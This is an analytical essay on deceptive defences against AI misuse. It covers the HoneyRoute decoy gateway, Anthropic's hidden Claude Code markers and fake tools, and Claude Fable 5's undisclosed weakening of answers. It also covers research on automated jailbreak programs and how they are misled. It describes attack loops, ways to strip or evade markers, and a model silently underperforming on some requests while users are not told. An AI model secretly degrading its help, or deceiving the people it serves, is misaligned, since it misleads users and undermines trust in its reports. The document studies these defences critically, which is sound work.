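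Customers may object to having their uploads scanned for other organisations' markers. Raz and colleagues point out that a token reveals nothing about a document's contents. But it does reveal whose document it is, and the provider may know who uploaded it. Someone uploading from a personal account might be a thief, an employee working from home, or a whistleblower preparing a complaint about the organisation that planted the marker. The researchers do not cover the privacy and legal rules for such cases, so a provider would have to decide whether to tell the organisation.

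## Sending suspect requests to a decoy model: HoneyRoute

To catch malware that doesn't upload marked documents, a provider could examine every request and have a decoy model answer the suspicious ones. Jin, an independent researcher, described such a system, HoneyRoute, in September 2026. Its weak point is the detection step, which flagged a large share of harmless requests in Jin's own tests.

The idea has a precedent in web security. *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots* (Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues, 2005) proposed that a server send unusual requests to a copy of itself with extra checks built in. If a request tries to corrupt the program's memory, the copy detects the attempt and undoes the damage. If the request is harmless, the copy answers it correctly and the user notices at most a short delay. The first detector can therefore be oversensitive without causing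 much harm, because the copy checks the flagged requests more reliably.

A conversation with an AI model has no equivalent of a memory error, so HoneyRoute's decoy can record a client's next ten questions but can't confirm that the client is an attacker.

### How the gateway scores a request

HoneyRoute's gateway is software that sits between the customers and the provider's models. It relies on a small safety model from the Chinese company Ant Group, described in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026). The gateway takes the 1,024 numbers with which the safety model represents a piece of text, rather than that model's verdict, and feeds them to seven much smaller classifiers, one for each kind of risk. The risks include attempts to talk a model out of its rules, requests for malicious code, and requests designed to waste computing power.

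The gateway diverts a request if any of the seven classifiers gives it a score at or above that classifier's own threshold. Each extra classifier therefore gives a harmless request another chance of being diverted. The advantage is that the safety model never changes. To cover a new kind of attack, the provider trains one more small classifier, which takes minutes.

After the gateway diverts a client, HoneyRoute turns the conversation into a fingerprint that records the type of attack, the client's apparent goal, and the style and timing of the requests. These fingerprints help train the next version of the classifiers, which is deployed only if it meets minimum scores on a test set. Jin ran three versions on consecutive days, and their overall accuracy stayed the same.

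This loop learns from clients that the scorer has already flagged. Attacks that the scorer misses never reach the decoy, so the loop can't learn from them. If the flagged clients include innocent people and nobody corrects the labels, the next version of the scorer may learn to flag more people like them.

### Two kinds of decoy

The cheaper decoy is a script that picks from a library of prepared answers, imitates the real service's error messages, and can plant bait such as a fake password or key. It costs almost nothing to run because it needs no model of its own. Jin did not test the library separately. In the experiments, the scripted decoy used the other decoy's answers with a fake credential added.

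The other decoy is a model from the same family as the real one. It adds nothing to its answers, and the system records everything. A different design, *HoneyTrap* (2026), uses several cooperating AI agents to waste attackers' time with vague and evasive replies.

A provider can already record what clients send to its real model, so a decoy that only records requests adds little information, though it does reduce the real model's work. Jin tested this with 250 requests, including 150 very long ones meant to overload the service. Diverting the suspicious requests cut the text that the real model processed from 708,077 tokens to 15,351. But the decoy then had to process those requests, and it was slightly larger than the real model.

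Whether diversion saves money depends on how much traffic is suspicious. If q is the share of requests diverted, c_M and c_D are the costs of an answer from the real model and the decoy, and c_G is the cost of scoring a request, Jin's cost formula comes down to this condition:

q(c_M − c_D) > c_G

In the overload test, q was about 0.98. If q were 1 in 100,000, scoring a request would have to cost less than 1/100,000 of what the provider saves on each diverted request.

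The recording decoy also does nothing to make an attack fail, because a competent substitute gives malware working commands.

### How many attacks the scorer caught

Jin's main test used 103 requests, 61 of them attacks. The scorer caught 56 of the attacks (a recall of 91.8%), and 90.3% of its alarms were correct (its precision). HoneyRoute's F1 score, which combines recall and precision and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.911. Scoring typically added 38 milliseconds to a request.

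| Detector | F1 on 103 requests | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| HoneyRoute's scorer | 0.911 | 38 milliseconds |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.939 | 68 milliseconds |
| HoneyRoute's scorer, with a larger model checking uncertain cases | 0.948 | 14.6 seconds |
| The larger model alone | 1.0 | 14.8 seconds |

The paper emphasises that HoneyRoute is 385 times faster than the two-stage system in the third row. Llama Guard 4 is a more relevant comparison, since it made slightly fewer errors than HoneyRoute (7 against 11) and was only 30 milliseconds slower. But it needs much more computing power and gives only a yes or no, whereas HoneyRoute produces separate risk scores that it can also use in its fingerprints.

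A larger test with about 1,100 requests showed a clearer difference between the two. HoneyRoute missed 12 of 600 attacks and Llama Guard 4 missed 47. However, only 82% of HoneyRoute's alarms were correct, compared with 97% for Llama Guard 4. Those figures imply that HoneyRoute flagged about 129 of roughly 520 harmless requests, while Llama Guard 4 flagged about 19. Jin accepts the extra false alarms because the system is meant to divert requests first and analyse them later, so a missed attack is worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable only if diversion does little harm to innocent customers.

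### Resembling the real model or planting bait

A decoy should answer like the real model, so that attackers don't notice it, and should help identify them later. Jin calls these aims fidelity and traceability. They conflict when the decoy puts bait in its replies, because the real model would not include it.

Jin describes the conflict using information theory. If A is the attacker's identity and S is the signal planted in the reply, traceability can't exceed I(A; S), the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one narrows down the other. A signal that carries more information usually changes the reply more, unless it looks like something the model might have written anyway. A log avoids the problem because it doesn't change the reply, but it contains only what the attacker chooses to send.

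To measure fidelity, Jin sent 300 harmless requests to each decoy and had another AI model, GLM-5.3, judge whether each answer meant the same as the real model's. The judge could not reach a verdict on some pairs of answers.

| Decoy | Agreement with the real model | Attack prompts that led to a traceable signal |
|---|---|---|
| Only records | 264 of 284 (93%) | All, through the log |
| Adds a fake credential to every reply | 19 of 249 (8%) | All |
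| Adds a credential only to suspicious requests, in natural wording | 224 of 252 (89%) | 25 of 30 |

The 8% depends heavily on the order in which Jin showed the judge the two answers. Reversing the order raised agreement to 80%, apparently because the judge then treated the credential as boilerplate to ignore. The figure for selective bait only fell from 89% to 85%. So the recording and selective decoys seem to resemble the real model fairly closely, but the test provides little evidence of how obvious constant bait would be to an attacker.

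The last column counts either replies that contained bait or conversations that the system logged. It doesn't show that anyone would use the fake credential, because the attackers in the test were scripts. LameHug and CLOSEDQUORUM, for instance, could not have used a password mentioned in passing.

Jin measured agreement between the two models on harmless requests, which matters for customers diverted by mistake. An attacker would care more about how the models answer suspicious requests, since the gateway diverts those.

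Attackers may be able to detect the substitution with a statistical test. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents one for customers who suspect that a company is secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. The customer sends 200 requests, then uses a copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely it was to give each answer. Too many very unlikely answers suggest that another model wrote some of them. When a substitute wrote one answer in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest services no more than 6.9% of the time, and the requests cost less than 16 cents.

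To run the test against HoneyRoute, an attacker would need a copy of the real model, and nobody outside the company has a copy of a closed model such as Gemini. The attacker would also have to use prompts suspicious enough to be diverted, because HoneyRoute routes each request separately and would send most ordinary test questions to the real model. A decoy closely related to the real model may also be harder to detect. In one set-up, the *API-TAIL* test never detected an earlier release of the same model when that release wrote a tenth of the answers.

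### Harmless requests that set off the system

Selective bait is meant only for attackers, but 116 of the 300 harmless requests (38.7%) triggered it. About 22% of the 300 scored above the bait threshold of 0.7, often because they were long sets of instructions. About 19% matched a pattern meant to catch attackers who probe a model by asking it to repeat a string, and a few did both. Jin repeated the check on 43 harmless requests from another day, and 11 triggered the bait.

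Someone who receives a fake credential by mistake may use it innocently. For example, a programmer could copy it into a project with the rest of the answer and set off an alarm when running the program. The provider would then have what looks like strong evidence against an honest customer.

Raising the threshold to 0.8 cut the share of harmless requests that scored high enough from 22% to 6.7%, but it also cut the share of attack prompts that triggered the bait from 88% to 65%. The change doesn't affect the pattern for repeated strings, so at least 19% of the harmless requests would still have triggered the bait.

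Diversion also affects many harmless requests. In the main test, the reported precision implies that the scorer flagged 6 of the 42 harmless requests, or 14%. But Jin reports a false-positive rate of zero at 95% recall. The two results can't both come from the same scores, because raising recall from 92% to 95% means lowering the threshold, which can't reduce false alarms. The zero may come from evaluating the seven classifiers separately.

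People who ask about computer security are especially likely to be diverted. The scorer flagged 9 of 30 legitimate questions, such as how to strengthen a web application's firewall. Jin then trained another classifier on 37 other harmless security questions and 40 attacks, and let it overrule the scorer in borderline cases. This reduced the false alarms from 9 to 1, or from 30% to 3.3%, without missing more attacks. Because the test included only 30 questions, the actual false-alarm rate with the added classifier could plausibly be as high as 17%.

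Jin simulated the correction by supplying questions already known to be harmless. In practice, a provider would first have to find out that it was diverting the wrong people, who would be unlikely to complain because a good decoy gives them no sign that they have been diverted.

In the larger test, the scorer caught every Chinese attack but also flagged 43 harmless technical questions in Chinese, which Llama Guard 4 handled well. Jin describes this as an open problem for anyone deploying the system.

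Longer conversations caused still more false alarms at first. A rule triggered by any single suspicious message flagged 73% of 30 harmless conversations. Jin then raised the threshold and added a rule to detect scores that rise from one message to the next. On new conversations, this version caught all 35 attacks and flagged 2 of 25 harmless ones. An AI model wrote all these conversations, so real customers might produce a different rate.

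According to the paper's ethics statement, "no user-visible behavior of benign clients is modified". The paper's results contradict this, because customers diverted by mistake get a different model's answers and may also get a fake credential.

### The same error rates among ten million clients

In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million clients, 100 of them malware, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produced about 10,000 false alarms. HoneyRoute's measured rates are at least 70 times higher. The table assumes that the system catches all 100 malicious clients and that each legitimate client sends one request like those in Jin's tests.

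| Jin's test | Harmless requests affected | Innocent clients affected for each malicious one |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion in the overload test | 7 of 100 | about 7,000 |
| Diversion in the main test | 6 of 42 | about 14,000 |
| Diversion in the larger test | about 129 of 520 | about 25,000 |
| Selective bait | 116 of 300 | about 39,000 |

Clients that send hundreds of requests would have many more chances to be flagged. Even the corrected rate for security questions, 3.3%, would flag more than 3,000 innocent clients for each malicious one if that rate applied to everyone. At these rates, a provider would mostly be deceiving its own customers, and an analyst reading the decoy's logs would rarely find malware.

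Other fast scorers have similar trouble. *CT0* (2026) reports one that takes 8 milliseconds and caught 88.9% of 2,000 harmful prompts, but it also flagged 6.7% of 210 harmless ones. Those harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, so it might flag a smaller share of the harmless prompts in ordinary traffic.

Much lower rates are possible with a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that needs little compute examines every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. In one version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. If a malware detector did equally well, it would still flag about 50 innocent clients for each malicious one in the example.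 HoneyRoute's scorer might make a useful first stage, but Jin uses it alone to decide which clients to divert.

In practice, OpenAI sends some high-risk cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then judges how dangerous it is. On examples chosen to be difficult, only 37.1% of the slower model's alarms about users' prompts were correct, and 24.1% of its alarms about the AI's replies. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms can overload reviewers and delay the detection of real attackers.

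OpenAI limits what a suspicious customer can do without relying on deception. It announced the arrangement publicly and lets security professionals keep full access by verifying their identity. Users can also see when Claude Fable 5 switches to a weaker model. Someone who knows about the switch can object if it was a mistake, but a HoneyRoute customer can't because the switch is hidden.

### Linking an attacker's changing identities

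Attackers can open new accounts, so Jin tested whether fingerprints could link requests from the same campaign when they were sent under different identities. The test used 30 campaigns, with six disguised versions of each. Given one disguised request, the system had to find the campaign it came from. To do this, it combined the safety model's representation of the text, measures of writing style and the risk scores.

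The correct campaign ranked first 56.7% of the time and in the top five 80.7% of the time. Random guessing would rank it first 3.3% of the time. In another test with 150 campaigns, the correct one ranked first 25% of the time. An analyst could use such a ranking to decide where to look.

The system did much worse when it had to decide whether two requests belonged together. Using the text representation alone, it found 28.9% of the true links, and about 10% of the links it made were correct. Jin blames this partly on the test material, in which many campaigns were nearly paraphrases of each other. A provider could face the same difficulty if several criminals copied one prompt or bought the same tool.

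The ranking test also assumed that every request came from a known campaign. A diverted client may instead be a new attacker or an innocent customer, in which case the best match would be wrong. A provider that closed accounts based on these links would wrongly close many of them.

### Jailbreak prompts are not malware requests

Jin tried to get attacks past the scorer by disguising them, rewording them and spreading them over several messages. None of the 100 disguised attacks got through, and only 1 of 40 reworded attacks and 1 of 43 multi-message attacks did. The scorer also flagged all 496 prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules.

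Jin's explanation is that the scorer responds to a harmful request's meaning, which stays the same however the attacker phrases it. This fits the one conversation that escaped detection, in which no message scored high enough to cross the threshold.

Many requests from malware, such as LameHug's and HonestCue's, don't look harmful. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes a model that readily wrote a function to list every file in a folder and its subfolders, which is a normal task for a system administrator. The ransomware that Raz and colleagues built presents its requests as document analysis, although the phrase "potential leverage" in one of them might arouse suspicion.

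The test sets that Jin lists include no requests from known malware, so the high detection rates are weak evidence of how many such requests HoneyRoute would catch. Its underlying safety model, *SingGuard-NSFA*, covers only risks that are recognisable from a single message, and excludes those that depend on earlier messages or on what the rest of a system is doing. OpenAI warns that attackers may get help by splitting a campaign into steps that each seem low-risk, and calls the problem under-studied.

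HoneyRoute would probably catch CLOSEDQUORUM's undisguised prompt, but so would an ordinary classifier, and the provider could then simply refuse the request.

Lowering the thresholds might catch more of the innocent-looking requests, but it would also divert more requests from administrators who send similar ones. A provider could instead divert only exact copies of prompts already found in malware. It would make very few mistakes, but could learn more from the decoy only if the client's next request depended on the last answer, as it could with a human attacker or an AI agent. LameHug had two fixed prompts, so the decoy's answer to the first would not have changed the second.

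## Hidden markers and fake tools in Claude Code

HoneyRoute ran only in a laboratory, but Anthropic put two covert measures into its coding assistant, Claude Code, which customers were already using. Claude Code runs on the customer's own computer, where it can read files and run commands. Anthropic aimed both measures at resellers and at rivals copying its models, not at malware. It has published no figures on what either measure caught, so the case is better evidence about secrecy than about detection.

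### Twenty-four thousand accounts

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competitor. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

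That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would probably not stand out for a working programmer. The prompts could look ordinary too, such as one that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of accounts that seemed to be working together.

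Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced them as Anthropic closed them, and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. Those customers may have contributed to the copying without knowing it. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers that record their customers' requests and sell the logs as training data.

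Anthropic connected the accounts by comparing network addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also built what it calls behavioural fingerprinting, which recognises patterns of use typical of distillation. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

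None of this required a trap. It is also Anthropic's own account, in a post that argues for export controls on computer chips. The general claim does have some outside support. Belanger (2026) mentions, in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, a study by Chinese researchers who found substantial signs of distillation in most of the Chinese models they tested.

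Abusers of this kind seem to be much more common than malware, which makes a tripwire more useful. If all 24,000 accounts had been active among the 10 million clients in the earlier example, about 1 client in 400 would have been abusive. A tripwire that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would raise about 21,600 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, a precision of 68%. With only the 100 malware clients in that example, the precision was less than 1%.

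### A request for fake tools

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, version 2.1.88 included a file that let anyone turn the scrambled program back into readable code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* quotes the company blaming human error.

The developer alex000kim examined the code and described a setting meant to counter distillation. When it was on, Claude Code added a field called "anti_distillation", with the value "fake_tools", to its requests. In a coding assistant, a tool is an action the model can ask the program to take, such as opening a file, and each request lists the available tools. The field made Anthropic's server add fake tools to that list. Anyone who used the recorded traffic to train another model would therefore train it partly on tools that didn't exist.

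The leaked code only requests the fake tools. Anthropic's servers added them, so the leak doesn't show what they looked like, how many customers received them, or whether they worked. It is also unclear how they could have spoiled a copy of Claude. A reseller sees what passes between the customer and Anthropic, but not what the server adds afterwards, so the fake tools would affect the reseller's records only if they changed Claude's replies. But if Claude had tried to use a fake tool, an honest customer's program would have reported an error because it had no such tool. Either the server did something subtler than the name "fake tools" suggests, or some paying customers risked broken sessions.

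A fake tool could also work as a canary output. If a rival's model later tried to use a tool that existed only as one of Anthropic's decoys, that would be good evidence of copying. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company looked for such attempts.

The client sent the field if Anthropic had built the feature into that version, the user was running the command-line program, requests went to Anthropic's own service, and Anthropic had switched the feature on remotely. It did not check whether the customer seemed suspicious. Anthropic may have switched the feature on only for suspect accounts, but the client code doesn't show whether it did.

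The trap was easy to avoid. A reseller's proxy could delete the field before passing the request on, so the server would receive no instruction to add anything. A user could also turn the feature off with a setting on their own computer. Requests sent through another cloud company, or from a program built with Anthropic's development kit, never included the field. According to Anthropic, resellers were already spreading their traffic across other cloud platforms. alex000kim estimated that anyone serious about copying Claude would find a way around the trap after about an hour of reading the code.

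The leak also showed that Claude Code could include a computed code in each request, which the server could check to see whether the genuine client had sent it. But users could switch off the part of the request that carried the code, and alex000kim could not tell whether the server rejected requests without it or only recorded them. This is the missing-marker tripwire in practice, with the expected weakness that a customer who had changed one setting would look the same as somebody using an imitation.

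### The apostrophe in "Today's"

The other measure appeared a few days after the leak. In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Schmalbach (2026) compared releases and found it in version 2.1.91 but not in 2.1.90. It was still present in 2.1.196, the current version on 30 June. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026), version 2.1.91 came out on 2 April, and its release notes did not mention the change.

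Claude Code normally sends its requests straight to Anthropic, but users can direct them to another server. When they did, the program compared that server's name with two hidden lists. One had 147 entries, including Chinese companies and known resellers of Claude. The other had 11 keywords, such as "deepseek" and "moonshot". The program also checked whether the computer's clock was set to a Chinese time zone, either Shanghai or Urumqi.

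It hid the results in a sentence that it sends to the model with every conversation, such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." In a Chinese time zone, the hyphens in the date became slashes. The apostrophe depended on the server's name:

| Name of the server | Character used in "Today's" |
|---|---|
| On neither list | Ordinary apostrophe |
| Matches the list of 147 | Right single quotation mark |
| Contains one of the 11 keywords | Modifier letter apostrophe |
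| Both | Modifier letter prime |

The four characters look nearly identical on screen, but a computer can easily distinguish them. With two possible date formats, they give eight combinations, or three bits. That is far less than the 128-bit token that Raz and colleagues hide in a document, and it can't identify a particular reseller or customer. However, *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) includes code from version 2.1.196 showing that the same block of text could contain the user's email address in plain text. If a reseller passed on the whole block, Anthropic might have been able to connect a marked request to a person.

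The marker was meant to remain in a request when a reseller forwarded it. Claude Code sent the request to the reseller's server, which passed it to Anthropic through one of the reseller's own accounts. To Anthropic, that account might otherwise look like an ordinary programmer's. The apostrophe would show that the request had started on someone else's computer and passed through a server on the list. This could help detect a network of 20,000 accounts, since the marker doesn't depend on the prompts being similar.

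Schmalbach did not capture live traffic and so could not confirm that any reseller forwarded the marker. Nobody has published proof that Anthropic's servers read it. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* (2026) calls it a reasonable inference from the design that the servers read the marker, which seems right, since the marker would have had little purpose otherwise.

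### Whom the marker would flag by mistake

Using a custom server address is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic's documentation explains how a company can send all its employees' requests through a gateway, its own server for controlling spending and access. Thereallo argues that the marker therefore mostly punished "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things".

That looks overstated, given the code. A company in Europe whose gateway was on neither list would have sent an ordinary apostrophe and an ordinary date, just like a customer with no gateway. Claude Code did not flag such companies, though they could fairly complain that it checked them without telling them.

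Other innocent users did get a mark, though many of their requests would never have reached Anthropic. imfing notes in *Use custom LLM providers in Claude Code* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies publish instructions for using Claude Code with their own models. Someone who followed Moonshot's instructions would match both lists, but the marked request would go to Moonshot's model. Anthropic would see the mark only if somebody forwarded the request to Claude, which is the behaviour Anthropic wanted to catch.

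Some mistakes would still get through:

- An employee visiting Shanghai who used their company's approved gateway would send a date with slashes.
- The program looked for its keywords anywhere in a server's name. "Minimax" is also a standard method in game theory, so a chess company with a server named after it would match.
- The right single quotation mark is the apostrophe that word processors insert automatically. A gateway that tidied up punctuation could turn an innocent request into one that appeared to come from a listed server.

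The last of these markers also occurs in ordinary traffic, which is the problem Spitzner warned about. The other two special characters are much rarer in English text and would make better evidence.

The marker was probably much more precise than HoneyRoute's scorer, because it tested for a specific route rather than a suspicious style. Only Anthropic could know the false-positive rate. A mistake would have done little harm by itself, because the marker recorded information without changing Claude's answer. Huxiu's *Claude Code 被曝用隐写术标记中国用户 引发隐私信任危机* (2026) reports that Anthropic closed large numbers of Chinese users' accounts in the same week, but nobody has shown that Anthropic used the marker to choose them.

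The marker would be almost useless for detecting malware. LameHug and CLOSEDQUORUM don't run Claude Code. QuietVault might use a copy already on the victim's computer, but the date line would then reflect the victim's settings and usually look normal.

### How long the secret lasted

The marker stayed secret for 89 days, from 2 April to 30 June. The Decoder credits a Reddit user called LegitMichel777 with finding it first, but Belanger credits Thereallo. Both published on 30 June.

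KOCPC's *Claude Code Found to Have Hidden Chinese User Detection Mechanism* reports that LegitMichel777 noticed that version 2.1.196 disabled a feature called Remote Control for anyone connecting through a proxy. The user took the program apart to see why, and found the hidden rule about custom servers. Anthropic's documentation confirms the Remote Control restriction.

Anthropic had disguised the two lists so that a simple text search of the program would miss them, but the disguise was weak, and Thereallo published the method for undoing it. Security researcher Adnane Khan then confirmed the marker in three versions, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026). Any tripwire in a client has this weakness because customers can study their copy of the program for as long as they like, whereas they can't inspect what a provider does on its own servers.

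Once people knew about the marker, they could easily avoid it. Thereallo lists four ways: changing the server's name, changing the time zone, altering the program, or wrapping it in another one. A reseller could also have its proxy rewrite the date line in every request, which would protect all its customers, including those who never updated Claude Code.

A reseller routes all its traffic through servers it controls, so it can remove a known marker in an afternoon, whereas a malware developer would have to replace old copies on other people's machines.

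Huxiu points out that a VPN, which hides a user's real network address, would not have hidden the time zone, because the program read it from the computer itself. Using a VPN did not trigger the check, though. Someone in Shanghai who used a VPN and Anthropic's normal address would have sent an unmarked date.

The literature also predicts that people will plant a known marker where it doesn't belong. Someone could have added the special apostrophe to an honest customer's requests to make that customer look like a reseller. No one has reported this happening, and there was little time to try it before Anthropic withdrew the marker.

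### What Anthropic said, and what discovery cost

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, responded on X that the marker was an experiment launched in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, according to The Decoder. Shihipar wrote that the team had since added "stronger mitigations" and had "been meaning to take this down for a while". In Schmalbach's comparison, the marker first appears in the release of 2 April, later than the March date Shihipar gave. Anthropic may have begun the experiment before it reached the public version.

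Agentpedia identifies version 2.1.197, released on 1 July, as the one that removed the code, though its changelog doesn't mention the removal. A week later, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted that the company had not published a detailed account. Customers therefore had no official answer about what the servers did with the marker or how long Anthropic kept the results.

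The strongest reactions came from China. Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused in June of the largest copying campaign so far, told its staff to stop using Claude Code. Its memo, quoted by Belanger, cited "back-door risks". On 8 July a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry advised users to uninstall or update the program. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the database claimed that the software could send users' locations and identity-related information to Anthropic without consent.

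"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer. Penligent reviewed the published evidence and found nothing in the marker that would let anyone run commands, steal passwords or copy files. But the time zone gives a rough location, so the privacy complaint had some basis. Alibaba's ban was an odd penalty, since Anthropic was already trying to keep Chinese companies off its models.

Opinion elsewhere was more divided. Agentpedia reports that the most popular Reddit thread had an approval ratio of only 73%, unusually low for one that spread so widely, and that its top comment dismissed the concern on the grounds that ordinary software collects far more. No figures show that customers left.

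The more lasting harm may be to Anthropic's credibility. Claude Code often has access to a company's source code and can run commands on its machines, so customers have to trust what Anthropic says about how the tool behaves. Thereallo did not consider the marker malicious, but wrote that hiding it "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Three bits of information about a proxy server seem too little to justify that doubt, particularly if the team had already built something better.

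### Whether it had to be secret

Thereallo suggests that Anthropic could have used a documented field in each request or announced the check in its release notes. But each request passes through the reseller before reaching Anthropic, and a reseller who knew about the field would delete it. This could happen quickly. The fake-tools setting was a labelled field, and within a day of the leak, alex000kim described how to remove it.

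A hidden marker, by contrast, can work until somebody finds it. Three months may have been long enough to identify many careless resellers, and closing their accounts would still have been worthwhile after the marker became public. Repeated use could also wear resellers down, because they would have to check every release of Claude Code for a marker it might contain before letting customers use it. One customer who updated too early could expose the network. The published record doesn't show how much of this benefit Anthropic got.

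Penligent accepts that providers may keep their fraud rules secret, because publishing them helps abusers. It objects to where Anthropic put this one. People expect an online service to watch for fraud on its own servers, but they don't expect a program with access to their files to hide information in its messages. A company that inspects its outgoing traffic could find and block a labelled field, but would probably never notice an apostrophe used as a marker.

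As a compromise, Schmalbach proposes that Anthropic tell customers that prompts may include routing information, without explaining how. This resembles the ideal decoy that Bowen and colleagues describe, which keeps working even when everyone knows that decoys exist. But with a client-side marker, the announcement would prompt resellers to take the program apart and look for the marker. A trap on the provider's servers could keep working much longer after such an announcement.

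Anthropic has been more open about other hidden measures. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it announced machine-readable marks in the text of new models launched in the EU from August 2026, under a European code of practice. The marks are meant to identify text as AI-generated, not to catch abusive clients. Willison points out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic also disclosed a safeguard in its model Claude Fable 5 that users would not be able to see working.

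## Quietly weakened answers: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, three weeks before users found the marker in Claude Code. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with some requests without telling the user. This is the clearest public case of a decoy capability, though Anthropic aimed it at people building rival AI models, not at malware, and dropped the secrecy within days.

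### What the system card disclosed

Willison copied out the original wording before Anthropic changed it. The safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Examples included designing chips for AI and building the systems that spread a model's training across many computers. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were. The card named three possible methods:

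- **Prompt modification** changes the text of the request before the model processes it.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it, to behave differently.

The card included no example of a weakened answer, so outsiders couldn't tell whether one would contain deliberate mistakes or just less expertise. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

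Anthropic handled other sensitive subjects openly. If a classifier detected requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology or chemistry, or attempts at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. According to The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the launch announcement described these three categories but not the hidden one.

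Anthropic added the hidden safeguard because its ban on using Claude to build competitors does little to stop people who are willing to break it. The company also worried about speeding up developers whose safety measures were weaker than its own. In a statement quoted in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic gave the example of foreign adversaries using Claude to improve their chips.

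### What an automated attacker learns from a refusal

Attackers often automate the search for a jailbreak with a program that sends a prompt, has a second model judge whether the reply contains the forbidden help, and rewrites the prompt if it doesn't. The judge can easily recognise a refusal, so the program gets reliable feedback from every failure. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* mentions a method from the UK AI Security Institute that improves its prompts according to whether Anthropic's classifiers flag them. An answer slightly worse than the model's best gives such a program much less useful feedback.

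Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, worked out how much difference this could make. Let m be the share of harmful requests that the provider's detector misses, and r the share of real successes that the attacker's judge recognises. In the worst case for the provider, the model would answer every harmful request that the detector let through. If the provider refuses everything it detects and the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of finding a working prompt in N attempts is

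1 − (1 − mr)^N.

If m is 1% and r is 90%, the chance is about 60% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500.

Now suppose the provider replaces each refusal with a harmless but convincing answer, and a share g of these answers fool the judge. The attacker's program then collects fake successes along with real ones. The share that are real is

mr / (mr + g(1 − m)).

If g is 70%, only about 1.3% of the apparent successes are real, so the attacker has the base-rate problem that defenders usually have. Someone who checks one apparent success by hand has at most a 1.3% chance of finding a working prompt, however many prompts the program has tried. Checking ten raises the chance to about 12%.

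To test this, Soosahabi and Namsani built a system that shuffles the words of a harmful request and has a small model expand them into about 200 words of harmless text. The system also adds a friendly opening and a follow-up question. These replies passed as harmful 43% to 98% of the time, depending on the judge. The researchers then ran three attack programs with 50 harmful goals each against two small models.

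| Attack program | Real successes when the defence refused | Real successes when it misled |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 10 of 50 on both models | 0 and 1 of 50 |
| PAIR | 5 of 50 on both models | 0 of 50 on both |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 3 and 8 of 50 | 0 of 50 on both |

GPTFuzz stopped after an average of six or seven attempts instead of about 35, usually because its judge had accepted a fake answer. An attacker could use a stricter judge, but it would also reject more real successes.

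*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a similar system called ProAct, which writes a fake answer whenever the model refuses. Some of the fakes are harmless text encoded in a format such as Base64 to look like disguised instructions. ProAct reduced attackers' success rates by up to 94 percentage points. With ProAct, the rate was below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations of model, attack and test set, but in 18 of those 48 it was already below 5% without ProAct. X-Teaming, an attack program that works through longer conversations, still succeeded 74% to 80% of the time against three of the six models on one test set.

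*HoneyTrap* reports attacker success rates of 6% to 14% in 100 hostile conversations, depending on the model. AI judges rated at least one reply as misleading in 53% to 67% of the conversations. They based their ratings on the text of the replies, so the ratings don't show that an attacker would have believed them.

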